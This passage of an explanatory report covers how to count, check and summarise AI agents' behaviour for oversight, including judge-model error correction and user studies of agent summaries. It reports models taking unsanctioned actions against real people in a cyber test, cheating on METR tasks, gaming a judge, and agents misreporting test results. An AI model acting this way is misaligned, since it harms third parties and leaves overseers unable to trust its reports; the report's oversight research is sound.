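Analysts therefore need a reason for each split. Task type is usually a good choice because it is settled before the agent starts work. Run length is a worse choice for the invented log because skipping the tests shortens a run, so an analyst who compared only short runs would partly be selecting runs by whether the agent skipped the tests.

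Software can help find reversals. *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) presents a method that compares the trend in a whole dataset with the trends in its subgroups, and reports several reversals in data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Someone still has to decide which comparison answers the overseer's question.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The unit of count can also mislead a reader. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In some runs, agents went beyond the test's scope and took actions directed at real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, lists 19 such actions in 10 runs. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

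Of the 122 runs, 10 went out of scope, or 8.2%. Those 10 runs contained 19 out-of-scope actions. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6%, which would wrongly suggest that nearly one run in six went out of scope. That would be correct only if every action had come from a different run. If each of the 10 runs had contained 20 such actions, the same calculation would give 164%, which can't be a share of runs.

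UK AISI explains that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Reporting the average instead, 0.16 actions per run, would suggest that the actions were spread across the runs. The number of actions also depends on how the analyst divides up the agent's activity, for example whether five messages to the same person count as one action or five.

The 8.2% is itself an average across very different models. The next table combines UK AISI's figures with one from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

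| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

"Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions" is true, but it doesn't show how the models compare because it leaves out how many times each one ran. Rates per run are better for comparison, though GPT-5.6 Sol's rate depends on a single run, and one more like it would have doubled the rate.

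The runs also differed in ways that could affect the result. Some had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. One agent left accounts and other material online, with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. A single run could therefore make similar behaviour more likely in later runs, and the model with the most runs after the material was posted would look worse.

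To compare the models properly, an evaluator would need to run each one many times on the same challenge, with the same correct prompt and the same internet access. They would also need to reset the environment between runs so that one agent could not affect the next, and check every transcript for unsanctioned actions in the same way. Even then, the rates would apply only to similar conditions, and UK AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters.

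Anthropic later tried a more controlled comparison by restarting models from the same point in a transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This is good evidence that the models differ at that point in that transcript. But the replays started when an attack was close, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos 5 would attack in 83% of fresh runs.

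In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that doing so would harm real people. This was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other providers.

### Three results from the same test

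People who agree on the unit can still get different results if they disagree about what counts as a success. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half of the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

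| What METR did with the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which four succeed honestly, two fail and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. METR's calculation is more complicated, and leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for the estimate.

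Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if a company wants to know how much work the model will do within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as success measures whether the model can get a passing score by any method. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It believes the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, partly because of its results on other benchmarks.

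The rule can also change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A headline using any one of the three numbers would be true to METR's data, but each number would give readers a very different idea of the model.

Which cases a study includes can matter as much as how it scores them. Both studies of pull requests began with the same 33,596 examples. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests from projects with certain licences, and only if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them. Developers accepted 68.0% of Copilot's pull requests in that set. Yu and colleagues kept all of Copilot's pull requests and counted those still open as not merged, and their figures imply an acceptance rate of about 43%. One could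 accurately write that developers accepted "most" of Copilot's pull requests, or "fewer than half" of them.

A judge model's cut-off has the same effect. Suppose a judge scores 2,000 runs by each of the company's two agents, from 1 to 10, for how likely it is that the agent misreported its tests. The analyst counts every run at or above a chosen score as a case of misreporting.

| Lowest score that counts as a case | Cases for agent A | Cases for agent B |
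|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 (1%) | 40 (2%) |
| 7 | 60 (3%) | 60 (3%) |
| 5 | 160 (8%) | 100 (5%) |
| 3 | 400 (20%) | 140 (7%) |

Agent A's rate can be anything from 1% to 20% depending on the cut-off, even for the same transcripts and scores. Agent B looks worse than A with a cut-off of 9 but better with a cut-off of 5. If the company raised the cut-off from 5 to 7 between two monthly summaries, A's reported rate would fall from 8% to 3% without any change in its behaviour.

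There may be no neutral cut-off. A low one makes sense when missing a case would be very harmful and someone will check the results, and a high one when each case leads to action without further review. Analysts can correct a rate for the judge's errors after checking a sample by hand, but they must first decide what counts as a case. They should fix the cut-off in advance, like the definition of "most", and print it with the rate. If the choice changes the conclusion, they should give more than one result, as METR did.

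### What zero cases can establish

Severe failures may be so rare that a sample contains none. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 runs chosen at random and finds none in which the agent destroyed customer data. "We found no data loss in 300 runs" is true, but a reader may take it to mean that the agent doesn't lose data.

If the true rate of data loss is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

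(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact version for small medical trials.

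If a reviewer finds no data loss in 300 runs, the upper limit on the rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the agent destroyed data at that rate, about one in 20 samples of 300 runs would still show no data loss, and a million runs would include about 10,000 cases. The true number could be zero, but 300 clean runs can't rule out thousands of cases. It would take 300,000 clean runs to lower the limit to ten in a million.

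The limit is higher for any smaller group within the sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 60 of the 300 runs were migrations, the limit for migrations would be 3/60, or 5%. The zeros in the UK AISI test are even weaker evidence, because the 44 runs were split among five models. If one of those models had nine runs, the exact formula would put the upper limit on its true rate at 28%.

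*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends trusting a report of zero cases only after asking how thoroughly researchers looked for the problem. If the reviewer would notice only half the cases of data loss, the limit doubles to about 2%, or 20,000 in a million runs.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and related runs provide less evidence. Suppose the 300 runs were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. If data loss depended entirely on the task, repeat attempts at the same task would add no information. The reviewer would in effect have 30 observations, and the limit would be about 10% instead of 1%.

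Most samples fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts at each task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.2, 300 runs are equivalent to about 107 independent runs, and the limit is 2.8%. An analyst can't estimate the correlation from a sample with no cases, so they have to assume a value or at least report the number of separate tasks. Runs can also be related because they share a model version, a prompt or a faulty tool.

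Even a very large scan can find no cases when the true rate is above zero. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI has scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for signs of similar behaviour. If a scan of 40,000 independent runs found no cases and missed none, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be 0.0075%. But evaluators usually give the same tasks to the same models many times, so the runs are not independent and the real limit would probably be higher.

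Even a perfect sample describes only the conditions it came from. If the company connects the agent to a new database, the 300 clean runs may be a poor guide to the agent's later behaviour.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from a test with no failures. A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone repeats the request many times. They therefore estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request, took the ten highest probabilities, and extended the trend to much larger numbers of requests. The chance of at least one harmful answer to *n* requests is:

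1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If each request had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 300 requests would have a 0.3% chance of producing one, but a million requests would almost certainly produce at least one.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. They tested answers to single requests, using Claude models from 2024. Applying the method to agents would require repeating whole runs many times, which would cost far more.

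### A statement that someone can check

"The agent tested its work in most runs" could be rewritten like this:

> In September 2026, the agent ran the tests before it reported success in 40 of 400 database migrations (10%) and 1,200 of 1,600 routine edits (75%). Each run was one attempt at one task. A fixed rule counted a run as tested if the log contained a completed test command after the last edit. A reviewer checked 100 randomly chosen runs and found two that the rule had wrongly counted as tested, so the true shares may be slightly lower. In the most harmful run, an untested migration deleted 3,100 customer addresses, which staff restored from a backup (run 1187, 14:22:07). This summary links to the tested runs, the untested runs and the reviewer's notes.

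Each part prevents a different mistake.

| Part | In the example | What a reader might otherwise believe |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator and denominator | 40 of 400 migrations | The agent tests most migrations |
| Unit | One attempt at one task | The agent worked on 2,000 different tasks for 2,000 users |
| Period | September 2026 | The figures describe the agent's latest version |
| Detection method | A fixed rule about test commands | Someone read every transcript |
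| Uncertainty | Two errors in 100 checked runs | The counts are exact |
| Worst case | 3,100 deleted addresses | Skipping the tests did no harm |
| Source links | Run 1187 and the lists of runs | The reader has to take the summary on trust |

The detection method is especially important when a model did the counting. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described the AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation as "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A similar model might count a run as tested because the agent claimed to have run the tests. A rule that looks for completed test commands would avoid this error, but it could count a command that tested the wrong part of the program.

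The kind of uncertainty depends on how the analyst got the figure. The analyst applied the rule to every run in September, so the counts have no sampling error and are uncertain only because the rule may misclassify some runs. If the analyst had instead read 100 randomly chosen runs and found 62 tested, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

The new version is much longer than the original sentence, at just over 100 words instead of eight. A monthly summary with twenty findings in this form would take about eight minutes to read instead of less than one, and a busy manager might skim it and miss the deleted addresses.

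A shorter version can keep the facts most likely to change a decision: "In September, the agent ran the tests in only 40 of 400 database migrations (10%), and one untested migration deleted 3,100 customer addresses." If the unit and detection method are the same for every finding, they can go at the top of the summary. The remaining details can go behind a link. The denominator should stay in the sentence, since putting numbers in a separate table did little to help readers of the IPCC's reports.

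Breaking down every rate by task, team, model version and time of day would also hide the important differences. Rates for small groups are erratic, and some groups are smaller than the minimum size that protects users' privacy. With enough groups, a few will look alarming by chance. It is better to choose the breakdowns in advance, starting with the tasks where a failure would do the most damage. For the invented agent, every summary should report the migrations separately, even in months when nothing goes wrong.

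## Testing whether a summary is accurate

The rewritten statement about untested migrations includes counts linked to the log, but someone still has to check it. Checking any summary means testing whether the log supports each claim, whether the summary leaves out anything important, and whether its stated frequencies match a recount.

### Precision and completeness

Precision measures how much of the summary is supported, and completeness measures how much of what matters it includes:

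precision = claims that the log supports ÷ all claims in the summary

completeness = important facts in the summary ÷ all important facts in the log

In the ten-action invoice run, the agent changed a test against its instructions and deleted a folder of sample invoices that had no backup. If those are the two important facts, two invented summaries score very differently:

| Summary | Precision | Completeness |
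|---|---|---|
| "The agent read the invoice code, changed the rounding and ran the tests three times. All 48 tests now pass." | 4/4 | 0/2 |
| "The agent changed the expected total in the test, deleted the sample invoices, kept a backup of them and emailed the user." | 2/4 | 2/2 |

Every claim in the top summary is true, but it would give an overseer no reason to look further. The bottom summary would lead the overseer to both problems, though its false claim about a backup might delay an attempt to recover the invoices. A writer can get perfect precision with one obviously true sentence and perfect completeness by copying the whole log, so neither score is very informative on its own.

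Both scores require someone to judge which facts are important and what it takes to support a claim. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a single line, which recorded 236 checked files and no fixes, and then reported "All clean." The line shows that the check ran, but not that it found no problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

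Checking a frequency stated in a summary requires a recount, because a few genuine examples can't confirm a total. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found claims such as "modified 39 files" and "added 62 new tests" in sessions where the log contained only a handful of file edits and a commit. For a summary of many runs, someone has to relabel the runs, or a random sample of them, without seeing the original labels, and then check whether a word such as "rarely" fits the new count.

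### Anthropic's ratings of computer-use summaries

When Anthropic began summarising how people used Claude to operate computers, members of its Safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. Sumers and colleagues defined accuracy as the absence of invented content, and completeness as whether the summary captured all the important aspects. Raters gave one of four answers on each:

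| Answer | Meaning | Counted as sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fully accurate, or nothing relevant missing | Yes |
| Mostly | Minor deficiencies | Yes |
| Partially | Major deficiencies | No |
| No | Misleading, or critical information missing | No |

They judged 96% of the summaries sufficiently accurate and 98% sufficiently complete. Both figures include summaries rated "Mostly" as well as "Yes", so the 96% doesn't show how many summaries were free of errors. It could consist of 90% "Yes" and 6% "Mostly", or of 30% "Yes" and 66% "Mostly".

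Raters also judged each summary by whether it was good enough to decide if the use was harmful. A rater looking for fraud might reasonably treat a missing test run as minor, but it could be the one fact a developer needs. The summaries came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

Even a small failure rate matters when another model combines the summaries. If 4% are not accurate enough, a report based on 400 of them will draw on about 16 bad ones.

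Sumers and colleagues found these aggregate reports harder to rate because they contain more abstract inferences. To rate a summary of one interaction, a rater only has to compare it with its source. To rate a report on a user's overall activity, they would have to read hundreds of interactions and then decide whether "probable advertising fraud" follows from them. Raters who agree about what happened in each interaction could still disagree about that inference. Sumers and colleagues give no comparable percentage for these reports. Reviewers instead checked them against cited and randomly chosen interactions.

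A monitored system or its user may also be able to influence the model that writes the summary. Anthropic keeps its summarising prompt secret to make such attacks harder.

### Checking claims with FaithDetector

Human ratings are slow, so Yang and colleagues built an automated checker, FaithDetector, based on their categories of misreporting by coding agents. It receives an agent's complete report and the conversation and tool records that came before it, but nothing from afterwards, such as a user's complaint. It picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the records, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, giving its evidence and reasons.

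For the baseline, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, the model they had used to develop FaithDetector, the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test used ordinary reports from their random sample, which contained 2,356 claims with a clear human verdict. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Checker | Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | Macro-F1 |
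|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 (87%) | 42 (2%) | 93.06% |
| Plain request | 289 (60%) | 78 (4%) | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. FaithDetector's F1 score was 97.21% on faithful claims and 88.91% on unfaithful ones, so its macro-F1 is higher than its score on the claims an overseer most wants to catch. FaithDetector, which gives a model better instructions and a set procedure, missed 63 unfaithful claims, far fewer than the 195 missed with the plain request.

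In one case, only FaithDetector caught an agent's false claim that a list had "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more items only if the user clicked a button. In another, FaithDetector wrongly flagged a report that an installation command had created a file. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file had not existed before and the command had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged it because there was no separate check that the file was there.

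The score has several limits. Yang and colleagues warn that the human annotations may share errors with the detector. They also excluded claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the records, but a checker in ordinary use would have to handle such claims. Because FaithDetector checks only the claims in a report, it could pass the invoice summary that left out both important facts.

Another risk is that agents trained with such a checker might learn to satisfy it without reporting more accurately. Yang and colleagues cite a system called Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated tool results learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from a judge model rose without any gain in accuracy.

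### A claim-checker that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also built a claim-checker for their study of agents' closing messages. Fixed rules produced 45.2% of the verdicts, and a language model produced nearly all the rest by looking for a logged action that supported the claim. To test it, they had a person judge a sample of 99 claims against the log without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
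|---|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model's answers matched the person's on 55 claims, or 56%. A program that always answered "unsupported" would have matched on 63.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, given how often each of them used each verdict. By chance, both would say "supported" for 66/99 × 36/99, or 24% of claims, and both would say "unsupported" for 33/99 × 63/99, or 21%. Chance agreement is therefore about 45%:

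kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The published 95% confidence interval is 0.109 to 0.262. The usual formula gives a wider interval for this table, about 0.03 to 0.34, but agreement is poor on either interval.

The model's errors mostly favoured the agent. It recognised 29 of the 36 supported claims (a sensitivity of 81%) and rejected 26 of the 63 unsupported claims (a specificity of 41%). An overseer who relied on it would have missed the other 37 unsupported claims.

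Someone using the model's verdicts could report that most claims were supported (67%), while someone using the person's verdicts on the same claims would have to report that most were not (64%). Both would have counted correctly and used "most" fairly, so choosing quantifiers carefully would not have revealed the disagreement.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rightly reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims in the whole collection were unsupported. They kept another model-based step, which extracted agents' plans, because it had passed a similar test with an F1 of 0.814 against a preset threshold of 0.75. Without the human labels, they would have had little reason to trust one step more than the other.

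### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If an analyst knows how often a judge model makes each kind of error, they can estimate the true rate from the one it reports. The reported cases consist of the real cases that the judge recognised and the false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for judge models:

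true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the failed checker, the formula gives (0.667 + 0.413 − 1) ÷ (0.806 + 0.413 − 1), or about 36%. This matches the person's count because the error rates came from the same 99 claims, so the example only shows how the arithmetic works.

Using these error rates to correct the figure for the whole collection would be wrong, because they depend on how the claims were sampled. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sampled the 99 claims by drawing separately from each of the model's verdict categories, so the mix of verdicts reflects their sampling. If they had drawn half as many of the claims that the model called supported, and the model had been wrong about the same share of them, sensitivity would have been about 67% instead of 81%, and specificity about 58% instead of 41%.

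The correction is also unstable when the judge is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The failed checker has a J of 0.22. If its specificity were 35% instead of 41%, the corrected rate would be 11% instead of 36%, and if it were 47%, the corrected rate would be 50%. A sample of 63 unsupported claims is too small to rule out either specificity.

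The correction is more useful with a better judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, for a J of 0.84. The researchers then corrected rates from 65,704 pairs, assuming the model's error rates were the same throughout.

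The frequency of rare behaviour is hard to measure even with a good judge, because a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 12 of 400 runs for test edits. The corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ 0.78, or 1.3%, which is about five runs. If the specificity were 97%, the corrected rate would be zero. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 hand-checked runs without a test edit, so reading the 12 flagged runs is much easier.

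A judge that misses most cases causes the opposite error, making the reported rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of fault. If a judge caught 20% of faults and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 50%. This is only a rough illustration, because the study measured sensitivity by type of fault, not by conversation turn. Still, when such a judge reports no faults, the overseer has almost no evidence that there were none.

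Comparing agents is harder still, because a judge's error rates may differ between them. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from the model Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. When he corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, the result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An analyst comparing two agents should therefore hand-label runs from each.

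Someone who has already hand-labelled a random sample of runs could report the rate in that sample and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate is more precise. With equal sensitivity and specificity and plenty of data, a judge that is right less than 85% of the time doesn't improve precision, whatever the true rate is. Even at 95% accuracy, it does so only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%.

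None of the seven judge models tested reached the required standard on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two AI answers, but GPT-4.1-mini reached it on another benchmark. For the rare faults that overseers often worry about, a judge model is therefore more useful for finding cases to read than for estimating how common the faults are.

### Agreement between judges

Running a judge again shows whether its verdicts are stable, but neither repetition nor a majority vote among several models shows that they are correct. If the failed checker had given the same 99 verdicts ten times, it would have credited the agent with the same 37 unsupported claims each time.

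Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, had Llama 3, an older model, judge whether summaries of meetings were faithful to their transcripts. Taking the majority verdict from several attempts raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) only from 68.2% to 69.1%. Having copies of the model argue opposite positions raised it to 75.1%, but also produced more false alarms. The researchers say that judge models are often fooled by fluent writing, and a judge that rereads the same text is likely to be fooled again.

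Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so using several as judges helps less than one might expect. The formula for related runs, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, also applies to judges if *m* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (10 ÷ 2.89). The correlation was higher among the most accurate models they tested, including models from different companies.

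*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. An overseer who treated a unanimous verdict as proof would have been misled on those items.

A judging model's confidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised judging model made 84 confident errors, and the middle verdict of three general-purpose language models matched the wrong answer in 73 of those cases.

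Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, since at least one of the judges must be wrong. Dubois and colleagues suggest using several models, or a model and a keyword search, to find unclear cases for a person to read. This is a good use of a second judge, but it will not find errors that all the judges share.

### What a human check needs

Dubois and colleagues recommend running the scanner, drawing a varied sample of its results, getting correct labels for the sample, and comparing the scanner's results with those labels. The sample should include every category the scanner uses, successful and failed runs, and cases where the scanner had low confidence. If the scanner reports only what it finds, reviewers must also read runs it did not flag.

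One careful person or a program can label objective facts, such as whether a tool call succeeded. Subjective qualities, such as whether a reply was harmful, need several labelers because people often disagree about them. Ideally, the labelers don't know what the scanner decided or what the researchers hope to find.

A sample that deliberately includes plenty of flagged runs has to be weighted before anyone calculates a rate from it. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 2,000 runs, and reviewers read some runs from each group:

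| Group | Runs | Runs read | Real cases among those read | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 1,900 | 100 | 2 | 38 |

Without weighting, the scanner appears to have caught 40 of 42 real cases, or 95%. Scaling each group up to its full size lowers the estimate to about 80 of 118, or 68%. This estimate is still uncertain, because finding two cases in 100 unflagged runs is consistent with anything from about 5 to 134 missed cases overall. Reading more unflagged runs would improve the estimate most.

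Dubois and colleagues consider it an open question how many runs to label. They labelled a quarter of their dataset to test the refusal scanner, which scored an F1 of 0.998. They then used the results to widen the definition of an indirect refusal, and compared the scanner with the same labelled set again. This is a sensible way to improve a scanner, but a final score should come from runs that nobody used to adjust it. Dubois and colleagues also advise repeating the validation whenever the judge model changes.

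Human raters can't label every sentence as accurate or inaccurate, because some sentences are true on one reading and false on another. Language specialists reviewed 770 summary sentences for Koupaee and colleagues and found that 131 (17%) were ambiguous in this way. Removing these sentences from the test increased agreement between models and people. Letting raters mark a claim as ambiguous therefore makes sense, but the category needs a narrow definition. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coder could answer "supported", "partial" or "unsupported", and chose "partial" 77% of the time, which left too few clear verdicts to test the checker.

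## What people catch and miss when they oversee through summaries

An accurate summary helps only if its reader notices the problem and acts on it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that does tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

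### Errors in plain view

Magentic-UI displays its plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots and a final answer. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, much as people might when they leave agents working and come back later. They could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

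| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the basket | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The pizza error involved a participant who also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The log showed that the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price six times and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

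Participants found the display long and repetitive. Many checked only the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust the result anyway.

Participants also differed in what they counted as an error. One received five of the six tuna recipes, noticed one was missing and considered five good enough. Others changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing the first results. The writer of a summary can't always predict which omissions will matter to the reader.

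### Three shorter displays

Because the full display was too long, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways to condense a finished run. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short text about the answer and how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent made where the user had not specified something. All three highlighted the relevant part of each screenshot, and participants could still open the full log.

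Participants judged three answers with each display, two wrong and one right. They could also reply that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
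| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification, but each display was used for different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants also spent longer with the specification and opened the full log more often, which could explain some of the gain.

Participants' reasons for their mistakes are more informative than the scores. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one added that they would have done something similar. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it can show a sensible sequence of steps without showing that the agent did one badly. Other participants were reassured that each point had evidence, although several did not open all of it.

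On average, participants ranked the specification first by preference and the full Magentic-UI display last. But when some of them ranked the same displays by how well they supported checking, the full display came first. People seem to know that detail helps them check, but to dislike reading it.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a new interface built around the specification. The interface showed the task, the answer and the full log, with a list of requirements and assumptions below. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had met it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item opened the matching passage in the log and highlighted the relevant part of a screenshot. For the aquarium question, a requirement might be that the calculation covers four visits,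 and an assumption might be that the family lives outside the state.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with a version of the standard display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| Measure | Standard display | New interface |
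|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
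| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as without it. Accuracy rose slightly, only because right answers that two people had rejected with the standard display were accepted with the new one.

They did catch wrong answers about 41 seconds faster. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report an effect size of −0.65, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also consistent with no gain in speed.

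The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, participants were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one (3.64 compared with 5.05). With the new interface, this difference disappeared. An overseer who feels unsure may look again or ask a colleague, but the new interface seems to have removed that warning. The interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88), and the calculation treats several answers from the same person as independent, so a larger study might find a smaller effect.

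Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to participants' confidence, but they did not test the interface without them. One participant remarked that a tick makes the system look completely confident. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface still showed a tick.

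Participants could also redo a task themselves in the browser, and many did, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so people may catch fewer errors outside the study, whichever display they use.

### Why returning to a finished run is difficult

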